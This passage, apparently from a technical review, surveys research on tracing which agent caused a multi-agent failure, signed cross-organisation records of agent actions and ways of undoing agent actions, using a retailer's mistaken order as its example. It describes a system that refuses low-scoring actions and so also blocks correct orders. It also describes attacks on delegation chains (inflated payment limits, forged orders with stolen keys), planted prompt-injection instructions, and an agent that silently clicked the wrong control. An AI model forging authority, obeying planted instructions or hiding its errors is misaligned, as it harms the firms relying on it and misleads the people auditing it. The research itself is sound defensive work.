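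The methods use different models, and the causal-inference and Opus 5 rows probably cover only part of the benchmark. But a plain prompt to a recent model found about as many of the right steps as CHIEF, which used DeepSeek-V3.2, so some of the special methods' advantage may have come from compensating for weaker models. Nobody has reported CHIEF's results with Opus 5, so it is unclear how much its graph would still add.

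CHIEF's scores in the table also depend on the investigator knowing the correct answer to the failed task. Without that answer, step accuracy on the short logs fell from 52% to 46%. CHIEF uses worked solutions to similar questions when it divides up a log, and a retailer would have to write its own. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a newer method with better step accuracy than CHIEF on both kinds of log, but both methods identified the agent at fault less reliably on some of the longer logs.

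### Whether fuller traces help

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not the full input to each model call. Without that input, an investigator cannot tell whether an agent misread a report or received a truncated one. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures lack the information needed for a reliable verdict.

They built a new benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures in three systems. It includes each agent's inputs, tool results and configuration, and a working copy of each system for reruns. They then gave an investigating agent different parts of the same record:

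| Material available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and a description of the task and system | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| The full trace | 66% | 30% |
| The full trace and the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

Fuller traces clearly raise accuracy, and the evidence is strong because the first four rows use the same failures and the same method. Inputs helped more than the system description, but neither alone helped nearly as much as both together. This gives the retailer a reason to store each agent's instructions along with its messages.

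Even with the full trace, the investigating agent was wrong about the step in 70% of cases. Reruns raised accuracy by only three percentage points, or about seven of the 220 failures. In Magentic-One, accuracy was 8% when the mistake fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third, possibly because an early planning error often has no visible effect until much later. The retailer's error is similar, since e1 looks like a routine update until the order arrives.

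### When experts disagree about the culprit

Some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues' three experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first-round labels, although they later discussed these cases until they agreed. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In one case, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. Both agents had made an error, but the benchmark allows only one agent to be labeled as at fault.

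GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. GPT-4o's scores were 44% and 24%. The samples are small, but they suggest that a single accuracy figure reflects both the model's mistakes and uncertainty in the labels.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have several defensible explanations, and that scores on earlier benchmarks were poor largely because those benchmarks accepted only one answer. Its own benchmark, MP-Bench, contains 289 logs. Three experts worked separately and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 56% were marked by just one expert, 28% by two, and 16% by all three.

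The experts sometimes disagreed about what the agents should have done. For example, one expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code. Similarly, in the retailer's case, someone who thinks a purchasing agent should trust the inventory database would mark only e1, but someone who expects the agent to question unusual orders would also mark e2.

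MP-Bench therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them, and compares that ranking with one from several runs of a model. The score, called nDCG, is 1 for a perfect ranking and gives the most weight to the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on logs from automatically assembled systems, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking. On Magentic-One logs, the model scored 0.44 and a random ranking scored 0.13. Combining models from different companies improved the score, and the best group of three reached 0.50 on the Magentic-One logs.

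These results support the claim that models can produce a useful list of suspect steps. They don't show how much of the earlier failure came from the benchmark, because In and colleagues changed the scoring, the logs and most of the models at once. An nDCG of 0.44 also can't be compared with a step accuracy of 14%. Each expert could mark any number of steps, so some of the disagreement may come from some experts being stricter than others. GPT-5 scored 53% on the clear cases in *DoVer*, which suggests that ambiguity explains part of the problem, but the model still missed nearly half of the steps whose labels seemed sound.

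Ma and colleagues test whether a diagnosis leads to a repair, so they don't need the answer key. Their system, DoVer, proposes a faulty step, edits an instruction or plan there and runs the agents again from that step. This turned 18% to 28% of failed Magentic-One attempts into successes, and confirmed or ruled out 30% to 60% of the proposed explanations. A successful repair doesn't prove that the edited step caused the failure, because a better instruction can also work around a fault elsewhere. For example, the retailer could stop the bad order by telling its purchasing agent to query any order above 100, but the forecast agent would still misread its reports.

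The retailer can run such tests on its own three agents with a dummy supplier. It cannot restart the supplier's order agent or read that agent's prompt, so it has to judge the supplier's part in e3 from whatever records the supplier chooses to provide.

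## Records that cross between organisations

Inside the retailer, an investigator can compare the harness logs, the database log and the agents' prompts. But the order in e2 leaves the retailer as a web request, and e3 takes place on the supplier's machines, so the retailer learns only what the supplier sends back. The supplier, in turn, has to decide whether to honour an order without knowing what led to it. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) describes a provider in this position. The provider receives an authenticated request and can see the effect on its own system, but it doesn't know the employee's original instruction, the limits on the agent, or whether a tool changed the task along the way.

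### What gets lost between e2 and e3

| Information | What the retailer has | What the supplier has |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | One identifier for the whole job | The same identifier, if the retailer sends it and the supplier keeps it |
| Originating agent | The forecast agent wrote the 500 | The account that placed the order |
| Authority | A standing permission for up to 1,000 units | Usually just a valid login |
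| Logs | Its own | Its own |

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) standardises the identifier that tracing tools attach to a web request. It travels in a header called traceparent, which has four parts:

```
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01

00             version
4bf9...4736    trace ID, for the whole job
00f0...02b7    parent ID, for this one request
01             flags: the caller may have recorded the request
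```

A tracing tool that receives the header must send one with its own outgoing requests, but it may change the value first. If it can't read the version number, it should start a new trace. A flag in the header shows that the retailer is recording, but it is only a recommendation that the supplier do the same, because callers could abuse it and a busy service may be unable to record everything. A companion header carries extra details for particular tracing products, and tools may drop entries from it when it gets too long. The supplier can therefore follow the standard and still keep no record under the retailer's trace ID. The header also has no signature, so it helps to match logs that both companies kept honestly but would be of little use in a dispute.

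Shared evidence takes effort, and many questions don't need it. Li and Xia propose that a claim needs it when three conditions hold:

- The claim depends on evidence or authority that more than one organisation controls.
- Someone has to rely on the claim without letting one side supply both the claim and the proof.
- The evidence has to remain checkable after a revocation, a failure or a dispute.

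The claim "the retailer authorised this order" meets these conditions because the supplier depends on the retailer's permission and may have to defend the charge months later, unlike "the forecast agent changed the row", where the retailer controls every record involved.

### Signatures from both ends of a delegation

A delegation chain is a series of records showing who passed a task to whom. For the bad order, it might run from a manager to the purchasing agent, then to the supplier's order agent, and perhaps on to a warehouse agent. In each link, the party that passes on the task is called the parent and the recipient is called the child.

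In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) compare ways of signing these links. They give the signing key to the "deployer", the service that hosts an agent, so the model never handles it. The deployer signs a hash of each output it releases, which later shows whose system released those exact bytes. The same record identifies the parent.

In the simplest design, the child puts a hash of the parent's record into its own record and signs the result. As long as the keys stay secret, this exposes anyone who removes or alters a link. But the parent takes no part in creating the link. Someone who stole the supplier's key could copy the hash of any retailer record the supplier had seen, then sign a new record stating that the retailer had ordered 5,000 units, and a verifier would accept it. Using a Merkle tree instead of a chain of hashes doesn't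 help, because the child still signs alone.

Liu and Yu's alternative requires both parties to sign the same message:

M = (H(parent's record), child's record)

link = (signature of M by the parent, signature of M by the child)

The thief can produce only the child's signature. To invent an order from the retailer, the thief would have to forge the retailer's signature as well, which the underlying cryptography makes infeasible. The protection has limits, which depend on whose key someone has stolen:

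| Stolen key | What the thief tries | Child signs alone | Both sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's | Invent an order from the retailer | Accepted | Rejected |
| Retailer's | Rewrite a record that the supplier has already linked to | Rejected | Rejected |
| One firm's | Rewrite the end of a chain where every record is that firm's own | Accepted | Accepted |
| Both firms' | Invent an order | Accepted | Accepted |

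Each record also contains a signed count of the records in the chain up to that point, so a firm can't hand over a shortened chain undetected. Liu and Yu tested their software on 27,000 altered chains, and it rejected them all. They treat this as a check that the code follows the design, because they had listed the kinds of alteration in advance.

To measure how much time and storage the signed evidence adds, they ran a small job on one laptop. A parent agent found a child agent through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different organisations discover one another and exchange tasks. The child then called a tool, and a local language model wrote the answer. Over 30 tasks, the job averaged 770.8 milliseconds without signed evidence and 813.1 with signatures from both ends, an increase of 5.5%. The version signed only by the child does less work but averaged 826.2 milliseconds,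 so part of these differences is probably noise. The evidence for a co-signed task took up about 2 kilobytes.

In a separate test on three Amazon cloud machines, creating a co-signed record took an average of 3.7 milliseconds and checking it took 5.0. These figures exclude the time taken by encrypted connections, a key-management service and the model. No test involved two independent companies.

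Waiting for a signature may matter more than the computing time. The parent's signing service must be online when the child accepts the task, and the delegation fails if the service refuses to sign or doesn't respond. Liu and Yu therefore recommend the simpler chain within a single trust domain, and signatures from both parent and child when a task passes from one deployer to another and the parent's consent matters. The retailer could use the simple chain from e1 to e2 and a co-signed link from e2 to e3.

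A co-signed link would not have prevented the bad order. The retailer's signing service would have approved the 500 units because the purchasing agent had requested them.

### Authority that should shrink as it passes on

A chain also has to show how much authority each party received. If the retailer approves a charge for 500 units and the supplier asks a payment company's agent to collect the money, the payment company should be able to check that the charge is no larger than the one the retailer approved. In general, each party should pass on no more authority than it received:

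Scopeᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Scopeᵢ

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested how well a receiving agent can check authority passed along a chain of agents. Their example is a healthcare claim that passes from a client to a patient's agent, then to a hospital's agent and then to an insurer's agent. Their system checks the current sender's identity separately from the authority inherited from earlier in the chain. It rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including an impersonated sender, a changed payment limit, a repeated request and an expired permission.

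In the attack that succeeded, the researchers altered the powers that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital, adding the power to approve reimbursements. The software checked that the right parties appeared in the right order but did not compare each party's powers with the next party's. The researchers ran this attack only against the chain check. To get the change through the whole system, an outsider would have needed the key that protects the authorisation.

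A separate experiment revealed a more serious weakness. The parties protected the authorisation with a code computed from one shared secret key, so any party that could check the code could also create a new one. The hospital's agent raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the code with the shared key and signed the request with its own genuine key. Every check passed, because a valid code showed only that some holder of the shared key had written the authorisation, not that the original limit was still in place.

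Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's signature attached throughout the chain, or using permissions that a holder can restrict but not widen. Macaroons, access tokens that date from 2014, let a holder add restrictions before passing them on. With either method, the payment company could check the charge against a limit that the supplier could not raise.

The full set of checks increased the median time from 0.02 to 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network time, and the data sent from about 0.5 to 3.9 kilobytes. These increases are small for a purchase order, so performance is a poor reason not to add the missing comparison.

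### Who signs the receipt

A receipt is a signed statement that a particular action or output occurred, and its value depends heavily on who signs it. Most commercial monitoring tools collect records on the operator's side, as the retailer's harness does. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that the service receiving an agent's call should sign instead, because it observes the call and doesn't belong to the party under examination. Figuera's protocol, Sello, would handle the order like this:

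1. The purchasing agent presents a signed permission that contains the retailer's public encryption key.
2. The supplier checks the permission, processes the order and writes a receipt. The receipt contains a hash of the request, a hash of the reply, the outcome and the time.
3. The supplier encrypts the receipt so that only the retailer can read it, signs the encrypted version and publishes it in a public append-only log.
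4. The retailer searches the log for receipts linked to that permission, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

This arrangement helps most when another company hosts the retailer's agents, because that company could otherwise rewrite their logs before the retailer read them. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send it to a real public log. Each signed receipt is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the order, because it holds only hashes of the request and reply. The retailer would therefore need its own copy of the order to prove that the receipt concerns 500 units.

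Sello also deals with stolen supplier keys. A thief could backdate a forged receipt but could not change the time the public log received it, so the retailer uses the log's time to decide whether the receipt came before or after the supplier cancelled the key.

Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and concludes that in none of them does the receiving service sign. This seems too strict for Signet, since Figuera writes in the same paper that Signet's servers sign receipts for their responses with their own keys. In most of the others, the agent, its platform or a gateway that the operator runs does the signing.

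Each arrangement leaves room for a false or incomplete record:

| Who signs | What the signature supports | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's platform | The retailer stands by this account of what it sent | It can leave out an order or sign a false account |
| The supplier | The supplier stands by this account of what it received and returned | It can issue no receipt, or sign one for an order that never came |
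| Both | Both firms' systems approved this order | They can collude, or both approve a mistake |

A receipt is most convincing as evidence against whoever signed it. The supplier's signature makes it hard for the supplier to deny e3. If the retailer denied placing the order, the same receipt would be much weaker evidence, because the supplier gains from the sale. The retailer's signature is the one that matters in that dispute, so it is useful to have both.

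Missing receipts are harder to interpret than false ones. An empty search may mean that the agent did nothing, that it used services that don't issue receipts, or that the log's operator withheld results. If the log holds twenty matching receipts and the operator returns only ten, those ten will still pass every check. Figuera lists three remedies: the log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, the retailer could download the whole log and search it, or suppliers could publish each receipt in several independent logs. The current version of Sello guarantees none of these.

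The retailer also relies on another organisation earlier, in e1, if it rents the forecast agent's model from a provider. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes that the provider sign a statement linking the request as the customer sent it to the response that came back. If an approved intermediary adds instructions to the request or edits the response, it signs a record of the change. In e1, the provider's signature could link the report to the reply "reorder 500" without relying on the retailer's harness. It would not show which version of the model ran or rule out a hidden prompt at the provider. Guan tested a prototype only in a local simulation.

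### Checking an A2A exchange after the event

A2A gives agents a common format for messages, tasks and results, but Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi (2026) point out in *A2A-ForensicTrace* that neither its specification nor its official software defines a tamper-evident record of an exchange. Two of them also wrote a companion study, so the evidence on after-the-fact checks comes largely from one group. Both studies assume that an investigator has a saved bundle of records but no access to the companies' live systems.

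*A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) presents a verifier that checks whether the records support a final claim. In its example, a doctor opens a case, one agent orders a test, a laboratory's agent returns the result and another agent submits an insurance claim. The verifier checks the hashes, then applies a fixed list of rules about which events must exist, how they must connect and what order they must follow. It accepted a complete bundle of records and rejected all 13 altered ones. In one altered bundle, the laboratory result was missing from the start, so every hash was correct and the verifier found the gap only by applying the rules.

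A similar list for the retailer might require a permission before the order, an acceptance before the charge, and matching order numbers throughout. It would catch a charge with no order, but the 500-unit order would pass because each step was done properly and only the quantity was wrong.

The cases in this test were synthetic and followed one set of rules. The verifier also relies on a trusted copy of the Merkle root, so two companies would first have to agree on who keeps it. The study's timing figures don't cover the complete check. One measurement leaves out the hashes, and the other comes from a different verification program.

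*A2A-ForensicTrace* checks the exchange itself for suspicious patterns. For example, it flags an agent that chose a lookalike of a trusted partner's AgentCard, the description an A2A agent publishes about itself. If the purchasing agent had ordered from a fake supplier, this check might have shown where it went wrong. The researchers ran 240 exchanges through A2A's official software, half of which contained one of six suspicious patterns. The verifier flagged all 120 suspicious exchanges, identified the right record in each and raised no false alarms. The median check took 1.61 milliseconds, rising to about 31 for a bundle with 1,000 records and links.

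The perfect score is weaker evidence about real investigations than 240 runs might suggest. The researchers fixed the inputs and rules in advance, and the model chose the same action every time within each group of 20 runs, so the test covered only 12 situations, each repeated 20 times. All the runs took place on one computer. Alshammari and colleagues also state that a valid receipt doesn't establish who was responsible for an action, why it happened or whether the record is complete.

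### When only the text survives

Text sometimes passes from one organisation to another with no record attached. Suppose several of the supplier's agents write a delivery report together, and someone pastes it into an email to the retailer. The pasted text doesn't include the agents' names, so if a sentence is false, the retailer can't tell which agent wrote it.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Implicit Execution Tracing, a form of watermarking that hides a statistical signal in the wording to identify the agent that wrote it. Each agent has a secret key. When the model chooses the next token, the key and the preceding few tokens determine which candidates become slightly more likely and which slightly less. Over a long enough passage, the favoured tokens appear more often than they would by chance. An auditor who holds all the keys scores short,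 overlapping stretches of the text against each key, then looks for places where the best-matching agent changes.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The best older watermarking method in each test scored between 2.4 and 6.5 percentage points lower. The signal did not significantly change the model's accuracy on mathematics problems.

The researchers also removed the agents' names from the Who&When failure logs. Without them, three ways of prompting a model to find the agent at fault were right in at most 4% of cases. Recovering the names from the hidden signal first raised this to between 21.5% and 24.5%, still well below the 33% to 54% reached when the same text had its names.

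The method works poorly for a purchase order, which has too few words to carry a reliable signal. Every agent must also cooperate as it writes, and the operator must be able to adjust the model's token probabilities, which companies that rent a model usually can't do precisely. Heavy rewriting wears the signal away. Nian and colleagues don't address forgery, and an auditor with everyone's keys could in principle write text that appears to come from any of the agents. A signature on the report would be better evidence whenever the sender can attach one and the recipient keeps it.

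### How much to show the other side

The retailer has good reasons to keep most of its records private. The forecast agent's prompt may contain sales figures, and a supplier that saw a standing permission for 1,000 units would know how much more it could try to sell. The supplier may want to hide its stock levels or the prices it offers other customers.

Encryption lets a company publish a receipt while hiding its contents, but some information stays visible. In Sello, anyone can see which service signed a receipt and a code derived from the agent's permission, so an outsider could count how often an agent used the same permission, and with which services. If the retailer loses its decryption key, it can no longer read any of its past receipts. An outside auditor would need the retailer's help to read them, unless the supplier had also encrypted each receipt for the auditor. Figuera suggests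 this option for regulators but has not built it.

A company can instead reveal only part of its records, such as a single order with a Merkle proof that the order is in its log. But it can then leave out records that are inconvenient. Li and Xia would require each partial disclosure to state its purpose, its intended audience, what the sender removed and any known gaps. They add that a hash can't replace a missing document, because it can show that the text hasn't changed but not what the text said.

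The two A2A verifiers don't yet solve this problem. Checks that reveal less are listed as future work, so for now an investigator needs the records that the rules cover.

In an ordinary dispute over an order, the companies probably don't need to share much. The supplier has to show what it received and accepted, and the retailer has to show that its permission covered the order. Neither company needs the forecast agent's prompt to do this, because the misreading in e1 is the retailer's own problem. The retailer could keep the prompt in its private log and share only the co-signed order. Sharing only the order is not enough if the other company caused the error. For instance, if the misleading report had come from the supplier, the retailer might have to disclose the report and the model's reply to support a claim for compensation.

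### Standards and adoption

The most mature standard for signed records of this kind comes from software supply chains. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published the document in June 2026. A company signs a statement about a product, such as a list of its software components. A transparency service checks that the statement meets its registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed proof that the entry is there. SCITT calls this proof a "receipt", but it differs from Figuera's receipts. A SCITT receipt shows that the service logged the statement, not that the statement is true.

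SCITT could carry records of agents' actions, because the service doesn't need to understand the statements it registers and companies may encrypt them. Each statement has a single issuer, so SCITT doesn't directly provide the two signatures that Liu and Yu want on a delegation. But different issuers can use the same subject identifier for related statements, so the retailer and the supplier could each register a statement about the same order number, and an investigator could compare the two.

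Birkholz and colleagues limit their examples to software, although they say the design works for other supply chains. In May 2026 Figuera found no draft from the SCITT working group that applied the design to agents' tool calls. Individuals had submitted proposals to the IETF for signed agent records, including one meant to work with SCITT logs. Liu and Yu also cite an unfinished IETF draft from May 2026 on auditing how agents delegate tasks. The retailer and supplier would therefore have to agree on the format of the order record themselves.

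Li and Xia's reference model, from September 2026, describes one possible form for such a record, called a trust-evidence envelope. A fixed opening section identifies the parties, the action and what the evidence will be used for. Each organisation then adds its own signed statements about the permission, the action, the result or a later challenge, and nobody can overwrite another party's entry. If the retailer recorded an order for 50 units and the supplier recorded 500, both entries would remain for someone to resolve. The envelope also has to show whether a permission was valid when the agent used it. If the retailer cancelled the purchasing agent's permission an hour after e2, checking only its current status would wrongly suggest that the agent had acted without permission.

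Li and Xia also warn of "evidence laundering", in which a compromised system makes a false account look trustworthy by putting it in a properly signed envelope. They propose seeking support beyond the producer's own signature, such as the other company's record or an outside assessment with stated limits. Their model is conceptual and has no prototype, so it is not yet known whether companies could fill in such an envelope at a reasonable cost.

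The records that companies use come mainly from the operator's side. According to Figuera, no service issues Sello receipts in 2026, and none has a reason to start yet, because no law requires receipts, there is no commercial pressure to issue them and users aren't asking for them. A legal requirement could change that, as could a payment system that settled only transactions with receipts. Customers might also pay more for services that issue receipts, but only if they cared about having them.

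Until something like that happens, the retailer's evidence about e3 would probably be an order confirmation, an invoice and a bank statement. A large retailer could get better evidence through its contracts, for example by requiring suppliers to sign each acceptance and include the retailer's order number and trace ID. A small retailer would have to rely on whatever its suppliers already provide.

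## Which actions can be undone, and what must be saved first

A signed order confirmation proves that the supplier accepted the order, but it doesn't cancel the order. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into its context, meaning the information it works from, and the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point because the context is only data. Inventory rows, orders and charges belong to the outside world, and software often can't reverse changes to them in the same way.

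### Four kinds of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what it takes to reverse their effects on the world:

- A read-only action, such as a database query, changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo.
- A reversible action has an exact inverse. For example, deleting a new file undoes its creation.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can lead to an acceptable result, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
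- An irreversible action has no compensation, or none at a reasonable cost. Deleting the only copy of some data is an example.

The paper calls the first class "idempotent", which usually means that repeating an action has no further effect. Setting the reorder field to 500 is idempotent in that sense but still changes the row, so "read-only" is clearer.

The purchasing agent's look at the inventory row was read-only. The retailer's five harmful events fall into the other classes:

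| Event | Class | How to undo it | What to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1, reorder set to 500 | Reversible | Write the old value back | The old value, 0 |
| e2, order sent | Compensable | Cancel the order | Order number, cancellation terms and deadline |
| e3, supplier charges the retailer | Compensable, if the supplier agrees | Obtain a refund | Payment reference and signed acceptance |
| e4, price cut | Reversible, as far as the price itself goes | Restore the old price | The old price |
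| e5, customer buys | Compensable at best | Cancel the sale and make amends, or accept the loss | Sale number and the price shown |

An action's class can change with time and with the other party's terms. A supplier might cancel an order for free until it packs the goods, then refuse. Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction as irreversible, but it would be compensable if the supplier gave refunds.

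Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model can't remove these costs once an agent has acted. The operator can reduce them only by changing the tools or the order of the work. For instance, the retailer could ask the supplier for an automatic way to cancel, or hold all orders until a fixed time each evening. They also score each task by the share of its tools that are read-only or reversible. If the retailer's agents can read the inventory, write to it, set prices and place orders, the score is 3/4. This score is only a rough guide because it ignores how often the agents use each tool, so an agent that spends all day placing orders could still score 3/4.

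### Saving the old state before the change

An action can destroy the information needed to undo it. To undo creating a file, the retailer needs only the file's name, but to undo deleting one, it needs the contents. Overwriting a value also deletes the old one. After e1 changes the inventory row from 0 to 500, the 0 is lost unless something saved it first.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

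- A version history or a copy made before the action holds the earlier state in full.
- Whoever wants to undo the action can write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

If the retailer had saved the old value, e1 would have met all three conditions until the purchasing agent sent its order. After that, writing 0 back would repair the row but leave the order in place.

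An operator can have the system treat an action as restorable by declaring what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep the copy. The operator is responsible for making the copy, and the software must confirm it before the action runs. The system checks for this confirmation. If the software can't confirm the copy, the action returns to its stricter class.

What the operator saves depends on the method of repair:

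| Method | What to save | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | A copy of the whole file, row or database | Restoring it erases later work |
| Recorded inverse | The old value and an instruction that puts it back | May not fit if someone has since changed the same value |
| Compensation | The references and terms needed for a further action | Costs money and may need someone else's consent |

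Waghmare and Sufi tested the first weakness on small text files. In all eight tests where someone edited the file after the agent did, restoring the snapshot erased the later edit. They also tested a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in all four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the four tests where they overlapped on one line, it left the file for a person to resolve.

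A recorded inverse can include a condition that protects later work. For e1, it might be:

```
UPDATE inventory SET reorder = 0
WHERE item = 'A17' AND reorder = 500;
```

This changes only the reorder field, so the pack-size edit of e6 would survive. If someone had already corrected the quantity to 50, the condition would match no row and the correction would stay. Waghmare and Sufi tried such conditional updates in the SQLite database. The agent's change was already permanent when its tool returned, so the database's rollback command could not undo it. The conditional update reversed the change if nobody else had edited the row, and otherwise left the row as it was.

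Another of their tests shows why returning to the starting state is a poor measure of success. An agent created a table, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also destroyed the new row. All these tests used small invented files and databases, and no two writers were active at the same time.

### Sagas and their agent versions

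Compensation has a long history in databases. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, wanted to stop long transactions from tying up a database and delaying shorter ones. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. The database guarantees that either all the steps finish or compensating transactions make up for those that did. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the steps, C₁, C₂ and so on are their compensations, and step Tⱼ fails, the database runs:

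T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the retailer updated the row, placed the order and then failed to change the price, the software would cancel the order and then restore the row.

A saga avoids holding up the database by letting other work run between its steps. But others can then act on a result before the saga compensates for it, as the customer did in e5. A saga also starts to compensate only when a step fails, and none of the retailer's steps failed, since each system did what an agent had asked.

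*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) addresses the second problem with separate agents that validate each step. A failed check triggers the compensations. An agent that compared new orders with past ones might have rejected the 500 units. SagaLLM also stores the information needed to run the compensations, and keeps it outside the working agents' contexts because models lose track of details in long conversations. For a trip, this information includes booking references, cancellation deadlines, prices and the dependencies between bookings.

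Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning problems. In one, a family of five is preparing a Thanksgiving dinner when a flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a revised plan that broke four stated rules, for example by leaving the oven unattended and allowing 30 minutes for an hour's drive. SagaLLM returns each person to their last saved position, restores all the rules and plans again. Compensation in this case means deleting part of a schedule, so the test gives little evidence about whether a supplier would refund a real charge.

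*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes another agent version, STRATUS, which carries out repairs in bounded transactions. It takes a checkpoint for each transaction, and an undo agent keeps a stack of the actions so it can reverse them. A severity score determines whether to keep the changes. To catch e2, such a score would have to reflect whether an order makes business sense as well as whether the systems are healthy.

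Kang and colleagues adapted SagaLLM's list of compensating actions and tested it with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecoms tasks. The average task score rose in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and business. It fell sharply in some of the others, such as from 0.455 to 0.211 for GPT-OSS-120B on the retail tasks. They caution that their version was not a validated copy of SagaLLM and that task scores don't directly measure prevented harm.

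Zhai and colleagues tested a related method for users who change their minds partway through a task. It finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and can't be exactly reversed, undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it, and then continues. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the results were about as good as restarting, but restarting threw away 14.6 times as many completed steps. The method can undo later steps unrelated to the conflict.

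Compensation requires knowing whether the original action took place. If a charge succeeds but the reply gets lost, an agent that retries will charge the account twice. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 36 workflows and 36 faults, tests whether agents that can complete a task normally can also recover from faults like this.

### Checking for a way back before acting

POLAR, Kang and colleagues' own system, looks for an undo before it allows an action. A person first writes rules about how to reverse each tool's effects. POLAR uses those rules and the current state to assemble a sequence of undo steps, then scores each step from 0 to 1. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step. A compensating step scores:

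w × (1 − loss)

Here w is the rule writer's confidence, and the loss reflects costs such as a cancellation fee. With full confidence and a loss of 0.3, cancelling the supplier's order would score 0.7. POLAR refuses any action that scores below 0.80, so it would block the mistaken order for 500 units and every correct order for 50. Such caution may be one reason POLAR raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations.

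By default, Waghmare and Sufi's system asks a person to approve any action that is compensable or worse, instead of refusing it. It has five classes, including an added "hard to recover" class for cases that need a person, an outside process or open-ended effort. For example, e2 is compensable if the supplier's software cancels orders for a fixed fee, but hard to recover if someone has to phone and negotiate. Waghmare and Sufi also class a message to outsiders as irreversible, because deleting it doesn't make readers forget it, whereas Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction.

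To apply the classes, Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use MCP. They labelled 333 tools as having no effect and 115 as irreversible. MCP servers can attach hints to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive", but no hint can mark an action as compensable. The hints implied a different class from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. Following the hints would have skipped approvals that the registry required for 20 tools and added approvals that it didn't require for 41.

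The registry has had no independent review, so the differences don't show which labels are right. Sufi, one of the two researchers, rated 148 of the tools with help from an AI system and mostly approved its suggestions in batches. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, and 67 were stricter. The 148 tools included all 31 that the registry labels restorable, but Sufi gave that label to only two of the 148. Many of the disagreements were about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it.

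A fixed label can also be too simple. In one test, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

Waghmare and Sufi then applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained malicious instructions planted in the data the agent read. They could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. Their system would have asked for approval before that action in all 29 cases, compared with 18 for a simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. All 11 extra cases depend on treating a web request as a possible leak once the agent has read data. When they treated web requests as ordinary reads, their system would have asked for approval in only 18 cases.

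The extra protection required only nine more approvals across 1,209 harmless runs, raising the total from 1,895 to 1,904. But both rules would interrupt people often. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished under the new system without a request for approval. The test replayed old records, so it can't show whether people would have approved the right actions or how the agents would have responded to a refusal.

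### Restoring the context and the files together

Researchers rarely measure how well recovery works. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. It classifies 269 as dealing with retrieval, but only 27 offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. The 27 also mix three abilities: correcting an agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished workflow and undoing an effect in the outside world, which Ding and colleagues consider the rarest. The survey isn't exhaustive, but they deliberately searched for work on rollback, so a biased search probably doesn't explain the shortage.

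*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports recovery rates for agents that work on files. Before each model call, the software saves the agent's context and a matching snapshot of its working folder. When the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The software then restores both the context and the files to that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent continue without rerunning the earlier steps.

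The researchers compared this with three other strategies on 82 engineering tasks, in which a checking program told the agent the first requirement it had failed to meet:

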